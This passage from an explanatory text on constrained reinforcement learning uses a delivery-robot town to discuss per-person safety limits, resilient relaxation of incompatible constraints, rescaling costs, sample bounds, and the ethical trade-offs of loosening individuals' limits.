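Letting the robot stay in its depot raises the slack further, to 0.4. The robot can then take each route on 40% of days and stay in on the remaining 20%. The town cannot have a delivery every day without breaking someone's limit, and the days without delivery shift the burden from residents to customers.

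Adding a third route would also raise the slack, but only to 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.067, if a resident with a limit of 0.4 lives beside it. That resident had suffered no harm before and may now suffer up to 0.4 units.

### Resilient relaxation

A designer can penalise loosening the limits and let the optimisation set the new ones, rather than choosing them by hand. *Resilient Control* (2020) describes an early version of this idea, in which a controller that can no longer do its original task after a disruption modifies its requirements and keeps operating. The paper notes that deciding how far to relax each requirement gets harder as the number of requirements grows. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) developed the method for machine learning in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, and Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) extended it to CMDPs in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

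In the notation used here, the agent chooses q and an amount of loosening u_i ≥ 0 for each person to maximise

r·q − h(u), subject to c_i·q ≤ b_i + u_i,

where h is the designer's charge. At the optimum, the marginal charge for loosening a limit equals that limit's Lagrange multiplier, as long as the limit loosens at all. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) works this out for the quadratic charge h(u) = (β/2)Σ_i u_i², which gives

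u_i = λ_i/β.

Limits that reduce reward the most therefore loosen the most. The same pattern appears in *Every Sample Counts* (2026), where each example used to fine-tune a language model has its own constraint.

For the two routes with limits of 0.4 and β = 10, the best choice loosens A's limit by 0.15 and B's by 0.05. The robot takes route A 55% of the time, and the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5. The person beside route A loses three times as much protection as the person beside route B, only because route A earns the reward. With β = 100, the new limits are 0.505 and 0.495, so the two limits are loosened almost equally.

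The new limits add up to exactly 1 in both cases, so they are compatible but have zero slack. A town that wants to give fixed limits to a safe learner still has to loosen them further. A learner that keeps adjusting the loosening u always has room, because a large enough u creates a margin for any policy. Ding and colleagues use this to bound the multipliers even when the original limits are incompatible. They take any policy and loosening that together leave a margin, and divide the gap in reward minus charge by that margin. In the example, a fair coin toss with both limits loosened by 0.15 has a margin of 0.05 and a gap of 0.15, so each multiplier is at most 3.

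Ding and colleagues' first algorithm improves the policy using the current Lagrange multipliers, loosens each limit whose multiplier exceeds the marginal penalty for loosening it, tightens each limit whose multiplier is lower, and then updates the multipliers. The average shortfall in reward minus penalty and the average violation of the relaxed limits both shrink as 1/√T over T iterations. The bounds grow with the number of limits, m, but not with the number of states. They assume exact evaluation of each policy, and Ding and colleagues leave learning from samples to future work.

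In one simulation, a robot had to maximise its time in one area while spending at least a set amount of time in each of two others, but it could not meet both minimums at once. The method without relaxation produced a policy that neglected the first area. The resilient version covered all three areas and earned more reward.

Hounie and colleagues ran the closest experiment to per-person limits. They trained a shared image classifier on data held by many clients and required each client's loss to stay close to the average. Relaxation loosened this requirement most for clients with many examples from rare classes. They ranked the clients by accuracy with and without relaxation, then compared the accuracies at each rank. Depending on the data set, relaxation raised accuracy at 77% to 94% of the ranks, but by at most 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. At the worst-affected rank, accuracy fell by 9.1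 to 23.3 points. They say the method is meant to sacrifice outliers for the majority.

A quadratic charge can also loosen limits that are already compatible. With limits of 0.6 and β = 10, it raises A's limit to 0.7, because the first small amount of loosening earns reward and adds almost nothing to the charge. A designer can prevent this by adding a linear term γu_i to the charge for each person. A limit then loosens only if its multiplier exceeds γ. With γ = 2, limits of 0.6 stay in place, while limits of 0.4 still become 0.55 and 0.45.

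### Rescaling costs

Changing the units can also give a larger number for the slack. Dividing each person's cost by their limit makes every limit 1. In the split-budget town with N streets, where the slack is always a sixth of each limit, the slack becomes 1/6. But a single trip past someone's house then adds N/1.2 units to that person's cost instead of 1. With 1,000 streets, this is about 833 units.

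Rescaling the costs does not help when the error bound depends on their range. Stradi and colleagues, for example, base their confidence intervals for costs on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range. Measuring a cost to within the slack then takes roughly (range/slack)² observations. That is (1/0.0002)² before rescaling and (833 × 6)² afterwards, or about 25 million in both cases.

The range overstates the number of observations needed, again because harm to each resident is rare. If the robot chooses a street uniformly at random, a resident's rescaled cost has a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/1.2, or about 26 for 1,000 streets. Using the standard deviation in place of the range reduces the estimate from 25 million observations to roughly 25,000. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the range, adds a term of order 5N, or 5,000 here. The reduction comes from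 the better inequality and would be the same in the original units.

Rescaling, like any change of units, can also change which policy attains the slack. With limits of 0.9 beside A and 0.3 beside B, the largest margin that can be kept under both limits is 0.1, at p = 0.8. If the margin is measured as a fraction of each limit, the largest is 1/6, at p = 0.75, which leaves 0.15 units beside A and 0.05 beside B. Rescaling by positive factors cannot make incompatible limits compatible.

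### Technical and ethical choices

Solving the linear programme, choosing an error bound and deciding how much data to collect are technical tasks. Choosing units is also technical if the units only help a solver, but it becomes an ethical choice once the town uses them to decide how much margin each person gets or how to share out the loosening. Whether harm to one person can offset safety for another is an ethical choice, and so is the charge h, which determines how much reward justifies an increase in someone's risk.

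The case for strict individual limits is that they are supposed to hold even when breaking them would be profitable. Resilient relaxation loosens a limit most when breaking it would be most profitable. The strictest limits may also belong to the people with the most to lose, such as someone with a serious illness. On this view, incompatible limits are a reason to find a less harmful action or keep the robot in its depot, even if that means fewer deliveries.

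However, designers often set limits before they know what must be given up to meet them. One person with a limit of zero could stop all deliveries past their house, including medicine for a neighbour. When limits are incompatible and the activity has to continue, somebody's limit will be exceeded, and an explicit rule at least lets people see and contest whose limit that is. Overly strict limits can also increase the violations they are meant to prevent. In Hounie and colleagues' experiment, some clients had larger violations on new data under the strict method than under the relaxed one.

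Any rule for loosening limits also affects the limits people ask for. With limits of 0.4 on both routes, equal loosening raises each limit to 0.5. If the person beside route A had asked for 0.2 instead, the same rule would have raised both limits by 0.2, to 0.4 beside A and 0.6 beside B. Exaggerating would have moved a tenth of the robot's trips to the other person's street, so the town needs some way to check the reasons for each limit before it applies the rule.
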